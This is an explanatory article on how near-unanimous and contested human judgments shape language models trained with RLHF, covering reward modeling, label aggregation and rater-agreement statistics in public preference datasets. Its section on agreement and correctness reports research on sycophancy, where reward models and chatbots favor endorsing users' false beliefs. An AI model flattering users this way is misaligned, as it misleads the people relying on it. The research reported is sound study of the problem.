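# How Much of a Model's Behavior Near-Unanimous Human Judgments Determine

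## How human comparisons train a model

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. After this stage alone, the model is a poor assistant. If a user asks for the capital of France, for example, it may continue with a question about the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that turn such a model into an assistant. It uses comparisons, in which a person, called the rater, reads a prompt with two candidate answers and says which answer is better.

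Nearly everyone would decide some comparisons the same way, but raters often disagree on others because of their taste, their values or how closely they read. How much the near-unanimous comparisons determine a model's behavior depends on both how often raters agree and how training uses their votes.

### One comparison, from prompt to label

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for training models on human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate them. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 comparisons. The developers used these comparisons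 to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that score well.

Comparisons are useful for training a model because judging a response is easier than writing one. A rater who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can still pick the better of two. Developers also use preferences where there is no right answer to check against, as Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*.

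MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, includes a pair of answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Answer A takes 53 words and leaves the matter to personal preference. Answer B takes 356 words and works through a list of factors. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the pair to illustrate disagreement over length. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each MultiPref pair on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Suppose that three of the four prefer A and one prefers B.

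Standard practice, according to Zhang and colleagues, is to label the answer with more votes "chosen" and the other "rejected". This discards the vote split, and usually the strength of each rater's preference too. Lambert reports that Meta used preference strength for Llama 2, requiring a larger score difference when raters felt more strongly, but the Llama 3 team dropped this requirement when its benefits shrank. Ties need a separate rule, and they are common in small panels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that MultiPref's two experts disagree on 50.1% of items. Many comparisons have only one rater. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labeled by one contractor each, so there is no record of whether anyone else would have agreed.

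### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number instead of the next word. The number means nothing alone. It gets its meaning from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the short necklace answer 1.7 and the long one 0.6. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the short answer is about 75%. Scores of 101.7 and 100.6 would give the same prediction. Equal scores give 50%, and a prediction of 95% requires a difference of about 2.9.

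Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels more probable. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which here is about 0.29 if the label favors the short answer and about 1.39 if it favors the long one. The training algorithm changes the reward model's parameters in small steps to lower the average penalty. Because the reward model uses the same parameters for all prompts, a label on one comparison also shifts the scores of answers no one has rated.

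Giving each answer one score ranks the answers from best to worst, so the formula cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) aims to remove this limit. A prediction of 75% for the short answer could also mean either that three quarters of raters firmly want it and a quarter firmly want the long one, or that every rater wavers and picks the short one three times in four. The usual interpretation of RLHF is closer to the second case, because it treats conflicting votes as noisy observations of one common standard, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that treats reward modeling as a kind of voting.

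### What a majority label discards

A second comparison is about the capital of France. Answer A is "Paris" and answer B is another question, about Germany. All four raters choose A. The raters split 3–1 on the necklace pair, but after the majority vote both pairs become the same kind of training example, with one chosen answer, one rejected answer, equal weight and no record of any dissent.

The alternative is a soft label, which keeps the vote share. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from MultiPref by counting one vote per rater and splitting a tie evenly, so the necklace pair would get a label of 0.75 and the Paris pair a label of 1. If the reward model could score each pair in isolation, a label of 0.75 would move the score difference toward ln 3, about 1.1, and keep it there, because a larger difference would make the dissenting vote too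 improbable. With a label of 1, every further increase in the difference lowers the penalty, so the difference would never settle. Majority labels assign a 1 to both pairs, and these hard labels remain the more common approach, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026).

Training on every individual vote does not fix this. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref twice, once on majority labels and once on all the individual votes, and tested whether small score differences identified the pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two models scored 0.458 and 0.438, respectively. A reward model that predicted a spread of scores for each answer, instead of one number, reached 0.615 and predicted which answer raters preferred just as accurately. So the votes contained some usable information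 about disagreement that the single-score models did not capture.

Discarding vote shares can change which answer ranks first. For example, suppose 50% of a population ranks three answers to one prompt A, B, C, 5% ranks them A, C, B, and 45% ranks them B, C, A. Then A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, and B beats C by 95 to 5. Halpern and colleagues explain that with full vote shares and unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training orders answers by their Borda score, the average share of votes an answer wins against the alternatives. B ranks first with an average of 70%, compared with 55% for A. Majority labels instead produce the Copeland ranking, which counts contests won, so A ranks first with two wins to B's one. The order changes because B's near-unanimous win over C weighs heavily in the Borda score but counts the same as a narrow win in the Copeland ranking.

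### From scores to behavior

In the last stage, the language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty limits how far the model drifts from the starting model, because the score only approximates what people want and hard optimization exploits its flaws. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the ideal result, in which the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(βr), where r is the score and β sets how strongly training favors high scores.

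Suppose the starting model gives the long necklace answer 80% of the time and the short one 20%, leaving other answers aside. With a score difference of 1.1 and β = 1, the short answer rises to 43%, so it is still less likely than the long one even though three raters in four prefer it. With β = 5 it rises to 98%, and users who share the fourth rater's taste will hardly ever see the long answer. Neither figure matches the raters' 75%. The raters' preferences determined which answer became more likely, but the final percentages also depended heavily on the starting model and the developer's choice of β.

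Current training recipes are longer than InstructGPT's. A September 2026 version of Lambert's book describes many rounds of training, specialist models whose skills developers merge into one model, and a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. AI models now supply much of the feedback that people once gave, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. According to Lambert, preference training mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, where one would expect people to differ.

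### The argument from limited agreement

Call a comparison near-unanimous if at least 95% of the relevant population would decide it the same way, and contested if not. An argument about the limits of human agreement as a guide for models then runs as follows:

1. Only some comparisons are near-unanimous.
2. The near-unanimous comparisons do not settle the contested ones.
3. So something else decides much of what a model does, and someone should choose what.

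The claim that only some comparisons are near-unanimous would be much weaker if most dissenting votes were mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three raters per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from one person misreading the post. But when Zhang and colleagues examined samples of split votes, they traced most of them to taste or unclear prompts. They traced some others to errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently. Small panels can also make agreement look broader than it is, since four matching votes are weak evidence about what 95% of people think.

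Whether agreed comparisons settle contested ones depends on how a reward model generalizes. Any dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible prompts and answers, and the model has to generalize to the rest. It often does this fairly well. When Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them, the models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labelers in the training data. If the agreed cases contained a principle that also decided the disputed ones, a model might learn it. But a reward model scores every contested pair whether or not the agreed cases determine which answer should score higher. If each agreed comparison sets an accurate answer against an inaccurate one of the same length, a reward model that adds half a point for brevity fits all of them. One that subtracts half a point fits them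 equally well, yet the two models rank the necklace pair in opposite orders.

Studies of finished models are consistent with this, though they test it only indirectly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models often match the human majority in clear cases and diverge sharply from it in contested moral trade-offs. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models with fewer than 25 billion parameters matched a ten-person panel's preference less well when the panel's consensus was weaker. Neither study trained a model only on comparisons where people agreed, so the mismatch could have other causes.

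The answers that agreement leaves open sometimes differ in substance, not just in wording. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. One person may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. The study showed Malaysian raters three answers to each of 107 prompts and asked which were acceptable. For 85 of the prompts, two or more answers each had approval from at least two of the three raters. That share can't be generalized to everyday requests, because the study had only 20 participants, the prompts were value-laden by design, and two out of three is far short of 95%.

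If the first two claims hold, something else must decide the contested cases, because a model has to respond somehow, even if only by refusing. It may not decide *much* of what a model does, since contested comparisons could make up a large part of a dataset but a small part of what users ask. The two claims also don't show that anyone should choose how contested cases are decided. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT was shaped by the preferences of contractors living mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who sent in the prompts. They add that no one can train a system to fit everyone's preferences at once, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems in general. That doesn't show that a deliberate choice by a developer would be better than such an unplanned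 mixture, or than leaving the matter to each user. The claim that someone should choose needs separate support, from the stakes of the particular case and the standing of whoever would choose. That support may be lacking when the choice is how long an answer about necklaces should be.

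## What counts as near-unanimous agreement

Researchers would need a large random sample of the relevant population to check directly whether a comparison meets the 95% threshold for near-unanimity. With panels as small as MultiPref's, they report related measures instead, such as how often two raters agree or how often the whole panel does, but these don't measure the share of comparisons that nearly everyone would decide the same way.

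### Majority share and pairwise agreement

The majority share, p, is the fraction of raters who choose the more popular answer, so it runs from 50% to 100%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines the population's preference as the chance that a rater drawn at random prefers one answer to the other. A panel gives only an estimate of that chance. With four raters and a true share of 75%, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

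Pairwise agreement is the chance that two raters drawn at random decide a comparison the same way. Either both choose the popular answer or both choose the unpopular one:

pairwise agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The same reasoning gives the chance that a panel of n raters is unanimous:

panel unanimity = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

| Majority share | Two raters agree | Four raters unanimous | Ten raters unanimous |
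|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 32% | 6% |
| 84% | 73% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 82% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 81% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two raters who choose by coin flip agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 50% indicates no shared preference. On a comparison that barely counts as near-unanimous, two raters still disagree about one time in ten.

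### What an agreement rate leaves open

A dataset's agreement rate, a, is the average pairwise agreement over all its comparisons. Two different datasets can both have a rate of 73%. In one, every comparison splits the population 84 to 16, so none is close to unanimous. In the other, the whole population agrees on 46% of the comparisons and splits evenly on the other 54%, so the rate is 46% plus half of 54%.

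The second dataset has as many unanimous comparisons as this agreement rate allows. Let u be the share of comparisons on which everyone agrees. Two raters always agree on these, and they agree at least half the time on the rest, so

a ≥ u + (1 − u)/2, which means u ≤ 2a − 1.

The unanimous share can therefore be anything from 0 to 2a − 1. If 95% support is enough, a near-unanimous comparison may have pairwise agreement as low as 90.5%, so the upper limit rises to (a − 0.5)/0.405, or about 57% when a is 73%. The lower limit is still zero. Collecting more comparisons with two raters each would give a more precise estimate of a, but it would not narrow this range.

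Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects an agreement rate for chance:

κ = (a − e)/(1 − e)

Here e is how often the two raters would agree if they chose their labels independently but kept their overall label frequencies. If the answers appear in random order and raters pick each side about half the time, e is 50% and kappa equals 2a − 1. An agreement rate of 73% then gives a kappa of 0.46, which means that at most 46% of the comparisons are unanimous, and possibly none.

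Kappa can be near zero despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for when an assistant should use a remembered preference, two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly controlled. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0.000. This happens when one annotator approves all 200 pairs and the other approves 199, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 99.5%. Studies with larger panels often use relatives of kappa. For instance, *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) uses Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha for three raters per item. Readers cannot work out the share of unanimous items from a single average of this kind either.

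### How small panels mislead

Counting unanimous panels can overstate near-unanimous agreement, because a small panel can be unanimous by chance or from a moderate shared preference. Four raters who choose at random between two options are unanimous 12.5% of the time. When 80% of raters prefer one option, a panel of four is unanimous 41% of the time.

How strongly a unanimous panel indicates near-unanimous agreement depends on the mix of comparisons in the dataset. Suppose majority shares are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, so that 10% of comparisons have at least 95% support. Averaging the unanimity formula over this range gives 2/(n + 1), so 40% of four-rater panels are unanimous. The fraction of unanimous panels that come from near-unanimous comparisons is very nearly 1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹, or about 23% for four raters, and the rest come from comparisons below the 95% threshold.

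About 18% of ten-rater panels are unanimous, and 43% of those come from near-unanimous comparisons. That share rises above half with 13 raters and reaches 95% with 58.

These figures depend on the assumed spread. In the two datasets with 73% agreement, four-rater panels are unanimous at almost the same rate, 50% and 53%. But none of the unanimous panels in the first dataset come from near-unanimous comparisons, while 87% of those in the second do. Ten-rater panels would show the difference between the datasets, because 17% would be unanimous in the first and 46% in the second.

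A strict unanimity rule would discard many qualifying comparisons when the panel is large. With ten raters, a comparison with exactly 95% support has a 40% chance of drawing at least one dissenter. For large panels, it is better to estimate the majority share and its margin of error.

The formulas also assume that the raters are a random sample of the population in question. Contractors who share an employer and a set of instructions may agree with each other more than the public would. Even with 95% support, the dissenters may all belong to one group. For example, if a religious minority makes up 4% of a population and all its members prefer B while everyone else prefers A, the comparison still counts as near-unanimous.

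### Strength and consistency

Near-unanimity is different from strength of preference. Everyone may prefer a letter without a spelling mistake but hardly care about the difference, while people who care a great deal about abortion may split evenly over an answer about it.

Near-unanimity also differs from a rater's consistency over time, which may depend on how strongly the rater feels. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two chatbot answers to their own questions, one written with access to stored information about them and one without. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of the repeats. They did so in 73.9% of the 46 repeats where they had first called one answer much better, and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it slightly better. With so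 few repeats, the difference could be due to chance.

People who often reverse their own choices cannot reliably agree with each other. Suppose each rater has a fixed probability of choosing A over B and decides independently each time. If 95% of all judgments favor A, raters who judge the pair twice must repeat their choice at least 90.5% of the time on average. However, consistency does not guarantee agreement, since perfectly consistent raters can still split 50–50.

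### Whether a vote expresses a preference

Some inconsistent votes may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should examine this before deciding how to combine votes. They distinguish four kinds of response.

A non-attitude is an answer that someone with no opinion gives because the task requires one. The idea goes back to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to some political questions had little correlation over time. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate. A measurement artifact results from a failure in the measurement process, such as a rater misunderstanding the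 scale. A genuine preference reflects the rater's actual values or tastes, though it may still be unsettled.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency:

- over time, by asking for a judgment of the same item on two occasions
- across framings, by changing the wording but not the meaning
- across orders, by swapping the position of the two answers
- across items, by asking several questions about the same value

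For choices between two options, a rater's score on the first three tests is the fraction of repeated items the rater answers the same way. On a 100-point scale, ratings within about 15 points of each other count as the same. Inconsistency over time suggests non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences. If one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive, none of the tests would detect the difference.

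The researchers first applied the test over time to PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations. They found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. In another case, one person gave both a 47 and a 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's prompt.

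All 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so they don't show what fraction of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes. The labels also involve guesswork about what a rater was thinking. The researchers called the "Hello" ratings non-attitudes because they could not imagine a preference that would explain them, but a lapse of attention might produce the same ratings.

Their test of framing used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Among three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In four other pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other, but 7.9% of the paired ratings put the supposedly less harmful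 one more than 15 points higher.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and that decision is questionable for the reactor pair. Its two versions had average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so raters as a group may have seen a real difference between them. The overall rates of inconsistency are even harder to interpret. The paper counts 35.7% of paired ratings in PluriHarms as inconsistent because they differ by at least 15 points, but that figure includes the four pairs where a gap could be correct.

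### The 18.6% of majority labels that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of the prompts in PluriHarms. To measure inconsistency, they used language models to sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each theme, they divided the variance of a rater's scores by the variance of random sets of that rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.2 points higher, on average, than raters above it.

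The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority judgment with a cutoff of 50. They compared panels from the full pool with panels from each half. The majority label changed for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. The 18.6% appears to combine these counts, since 28 of the 150 prompts is 18.7%. Filtering would normally mean keeping only the more consistent raters, which changed 11.3% of the labels.

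Even the 11.3% figure would probably not carry over to ordinary data, because Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately oversampled borderline prompts in *PluriHarms*. A small shift in ratings can flip the labels of such prompts. Removing a random half of the raters would also change some labels in panels of five, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report this baseline.

The inconsistency ratio may also penalize careful judgment. A theme can include both mild and severe requests, and a rater who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than one who gives every request a 90. This could partly explain why the supposedly consistent raters were harsher.

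Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters who pass attention checks are still inconsistent, so inattention alone does not explain the problem. Demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers could not easily use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. But the flipped labels concern ratings of prompts, not choices between two answers, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, which is where near-unanimity is most likely.

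The findings matter more for interpreting contested comparisons. Suppose everyone with a preference favors A, but one vote in five is a coin flip. A then gets 90% of the votes and misses the threshold, although no one prefers B. Artifacts can also inflate agreement. If tired raters pick whichever answer comes first, and everyone sees the answers in the same order, the votes will agree because of the page layout.

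### Agreement and correctness

Raters can also agree on a worse answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example from the Infinity-Chat dataset, in which 25 raters judged two explanations of a linear graph, a set of points joined in a line. The correct explanation states that each point connects to two others, except at the ends. The false one states that every point has two connections, which describes a closed loop and contradicts its own example, a line of five points from A to E.

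On a scale from 1 to 5, the false answer averaged 3.92 and the correct one 3.20. Scores for the false answer also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.74 against 1.26. Raters leaned toward the false answer on average, but we cannot tell from these figures whether 95% of people would choose it. They may have preferred it because it was short, while the correct answer went on to discuss applications and related concepts. Still, a reward model trained on that preference would learn to favor a false definition.

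Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, could produce a similar lean across many topics. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human votes would make a reward model favor it. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, they pair each answer that endorses the belief with each answer that corrects it, and convert the share of raters who prefer the endorsement into log-odds, ln(share/(1 − share)). If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model and data are unlimited, the reward model gives endorsements a higher average score than corrections exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

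Near-unanimous comparisons have a large effect on this average. Suppose an endorsement beats nine corrections by 60 to 40 and loses to a tenth by 99 to 1. Each win contributes 0.41 and the loss contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.09. The reward model would score corrections higher on average, even though the endorsement won nine of the ten comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of prompts, responses that endorsed the wrong answer scored higher on average than responses that corrected it. This is indirect evidence about raters, since a reward model's scores also depend on how it generalizes.

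The votes themselves favor validating answers less strongly and less uniformly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three preference datasets validated the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate, but for invalid moral or interpersonal claims it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preferred answers to requests for personal advice were more emotionally validating but no more likely to accept the user's framing.

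Experiments with chatbots also give mixed results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed one version of a chatbot to put accuracy first and another to put agreement first. On factual questions where a simulated user pushed back, the first version's accuracy was 81.9% and the second's was 8.7%. Yet people who discussed policy or worked on emails with the accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying, though they were not choosing between true and false answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of 500 participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, liked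 a more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the standard one, if anything.

More often, preference and correctness agree. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people expressed a preference in 57 of 96 comparisons, and 41 of those preferences matched an automated correctness score. Documented preferences for flattering answers are also well short of 95%. A near-unanimous error would require most raters to make the same mistake, which is most likely when they all lack the same knowledge. In that case, adding raters from the same population would measure the majority share more precisely but wouldn't make the preferred answer more accurate.

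## How often raters agree in public preference datasets

Most public preference datasets record only one rater per comparison, so they can't be used to measure how often people agree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists one rater per prompt for both HH-RLHF and PRISM. A few datasets have several votes on the same pair. Their published agreement figures range from poor to nearly perfect, largely because researchers handled ties and outlying votes differently.

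### Seven sets of comparisons

The oldest figures come from TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked labelers to choose the better of two summaries, and two labelers agreed about 72% of the time. Most comparisons had only one labeler. For their work on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues kept the 3,217 comparisons that had at least two.

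MultiPref has four raters per pair and allows ties. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has three to five. Its raters scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and then chose between the two answers, but Nvidia's first release left out the choices. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference between the two helpfulness scores. They counted a difference of one point as a slight preference, two or more points as a significant one, and equal scores as a tie.

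Nvidia later released the raters' direct choices between responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters chose from six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie. They could also reject both responses as invalid. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale for a larger set that includes science, programming and 13 languages other than English.

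In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) drew 720 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and had two people re-judge each one. The raters were 33 people on a graduate computer science course, and their instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

The last dataset, Community Alignment, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each.

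| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters each | Ties | Agreement | Unanimous panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 3,217 with repeat labels | 7.56 on average | Choice between two | 72% pairwise; 84% average majority share | At most 68% |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4 | Allowed; 26% of votes | Kappa 0.268; 63% average majority share | At most 50% |
| HelpSteer2 | About 12,000 | 3–5 | Equal scores | Kappa 0.389; 74% average majority share | At most 76% |
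| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 after cleaning | 3–5 | No tie option | Kappa 0.489 before cleaning, 0.878 after | Distorted by cleaning |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 after cleaning | 3–5 | No tie option | Kappa 0.890 after cleaning | Distorted by cleaning |
| Anthropic sample | 720 | 2 | "No preference" allowed | 59% pairwise; kappa 0.40 | About 50% |
| Community Alignment | 2,582 prompts | 10 or more | One choice among four | Not comparable | Not comparable |

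The 72% for TL;DR covers the project's labelers in general, while the 84% covers only the comparisons with repeat labels. The kappas are weighted, so opposite strong preferences lower them more than opposite slight ones.

The limits on how many panels can be unanimous follow from other published figures. In TL;DR, the majority share averages 84% and is at least 50% on every comparison, so at most 68% of panels can be unanimous. In MultiPref, the two experts disagree on 50.1% of pairs, so all four raters can agree on at most 49.9%.

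Community Alignment's larger panels would make it the best source for finding near-unanimous comparisons, but each rater picked one answer out of four, which does not rank the other three. For the first turn of each conversation, a model wrote three of the four answers with instructions to represent diverse values, so agreement on these answers probably understates agreement on ordinary ones.

### What "diverging" counts

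Zhang and colleagues found "diverging preferences" in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

Consider four possible panels:

- Three raters slightly prefer A and one clearly prefers B. The pair diverges.
- Two raters slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B. The pair does not diverge, although the vote is evenly split.
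- One rater clearly prefers A and three call it a tie. The pair does not diverge, because no one prefers B.
- All four raters prefer A. The pair does not diverge.

Only the last panel is unanimous, so the remaining 61% of MultiPref and 76% of HelpSteer2 are not the shares of pairs on which raters agreed.

The definition can also make disagreement look more severe than it is, since a pair can count as diverging when only one rater has a significant preference. In a smaller group, 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least two raters significantly preferred opposite answers. HelpSteer2 therefore has a smaller share of diverging pairs but a larger share of these direct conflicts. That may be partly because Zhang and colleagues inferred the strength of HelpSteer2's preferences from score differences, while MultiPref's raters stated it themselves.

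### How ties lower the majority share

Halpern and colleagues report an average majority share of 63% for MultiPref, which is too low if four people each pick one of two answers. Even if all four flipped coins, the more popular answer would receive 69% of the votes on average, because the majority is whichever answer gets more votes.

Ties explain the low figure. Halpern and colleagues write that they exclude tie votes, but the vote shares they list for MultiPref are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The more popular answer can have a 25% share only if one rater chose it and the other three called a tie. If they had removed ties before dividing, votes of two to one would also have produced shares of two thirds. They do not seem to have dropped whole pairs with ties. Their 9,413 pairs are 90% of MultiPref, and the missing 10% matches the share of prompts they set aside for testing.

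*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to learn the strength of preferences, reports that 26.32% of MultiPref's votes are ties, excluding the longest texts. Together, the two papers imply that of every 100 votes, about 63 go to the more popular answer, 26 are ties and 11 go to the other answer. The majority share is then 63% if ties count against the majority, 76% if each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, and 86% if ties are left out.

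The 86% figure is probably a little too high. If 11% of votes oppose the majority, a panel of four has about 0.43 opposing votes on average. At least 39% of panels have one or more, so very few can be split two against two.

Ties probably lower the HelpSteer2 figure as well. Coin flips would give an average majority share of 75% with three raters and 69% with four or five, so the reported 74% would be close to chance if every rater had picked a side. But a kappa of 0.389 is well above chance. Halpern and colleagues also list 21,000 pairs for HelpSteer2, almost twice as many as Zhang and colleagues. The dataset has about 11,000 prompts with two answers each, so the larger number is probably a count of answers, not pairs.

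A rater who calls two answers tied may still see a small difference between them. Wang and colleagues left out the tie option in HelpSteer2-Preference so that raters would look harder for small differences. Among pairs whose answers had received equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed an overall preference for one answer. Some of these may be slight preferences that nearly everyone shares but a five-point score is too coarse to record. But Wang and colleagues had already removed outlying votes, so the 45.5% overstates how consistent the raters were.

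### How cleaning creates agreement

Before cleaning, the kappa for HelpSteer2-Preference was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar votes on each task and dropped the 10% of tasks on which those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Next they averaged the three votes and excluded the 22% of remaining tasks whose average rounded to zero, which raised kappa to 0.878. These steps removed about 30% of the original tasks and many of the dissenting votes on the rest.

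Suppose five raters give a pair the votes −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favor the first answer and positive numbers the second. The three most similar votes are 1, 2 and 2, and their average rounds to 2, so the dataset records the second answer as better. Two of the five raters preferred the first answer, one of them strongly, but the three votes left after cleaning all favor the second.

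A task with five raters cannot fail the similarity test, because at least three of the five must favor the same answer, and any three votes for the same answer are within two points of each other. The tasks that fail have three or four raters.

A kappa calculated after this kind of cleaning reveals little about how much raters agreed overall. If three raters chose among the six options at random, about 28% of tasks would pass the similarity test, and the votes on those tasks would have a kappa of about 0.8. Real raters did far better, with 90% of tasks passing, but the final kappa hardly reflects that difference.

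HelpSteer3-Preference went through similar cleaning, and its kappa of 0.890 has the same problem. Wang and colleagues credit the high kappa to strict recruitment of raters, quality control, and the removal of outlying votes and samples with high disagreement. Recruitment and quality control may well have helped, but the removal alone could account for most of it.

Dsouza and Kovatchev applied a simpler filter to the Anthropic sample, removing the 13% of comparisons on which the two raters were furthest apart. The share with matching responses rose from 59% to 67%, close to the 68% (59 out of 87) expected from deleting disagreements alone.

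Wang and colleagues had good reason to remove careless votes, which make the labels used to train a reward model less reliable. But their filter also removes sincere minority preferences, so we cannot tell from the cleaned figures how many comparisons nearly everyone would decide the same way.

### Agreement after discussion

Discussion can also increase agreement between raters. Researchers on the TL;DR project agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, and on about 95% after discussion. By the 2a − 1 limit, at most 30% to 60% of comparisons could be unanimous before discussion, and at most about 90% after it.

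This suggests that many of the first disagreements did not reflect lasting differences in taste. One researcher may have missed an error that the other could point out. A summary can be checked against the original post, whereas no similar check can settle whether gold or silver makes a better gift.

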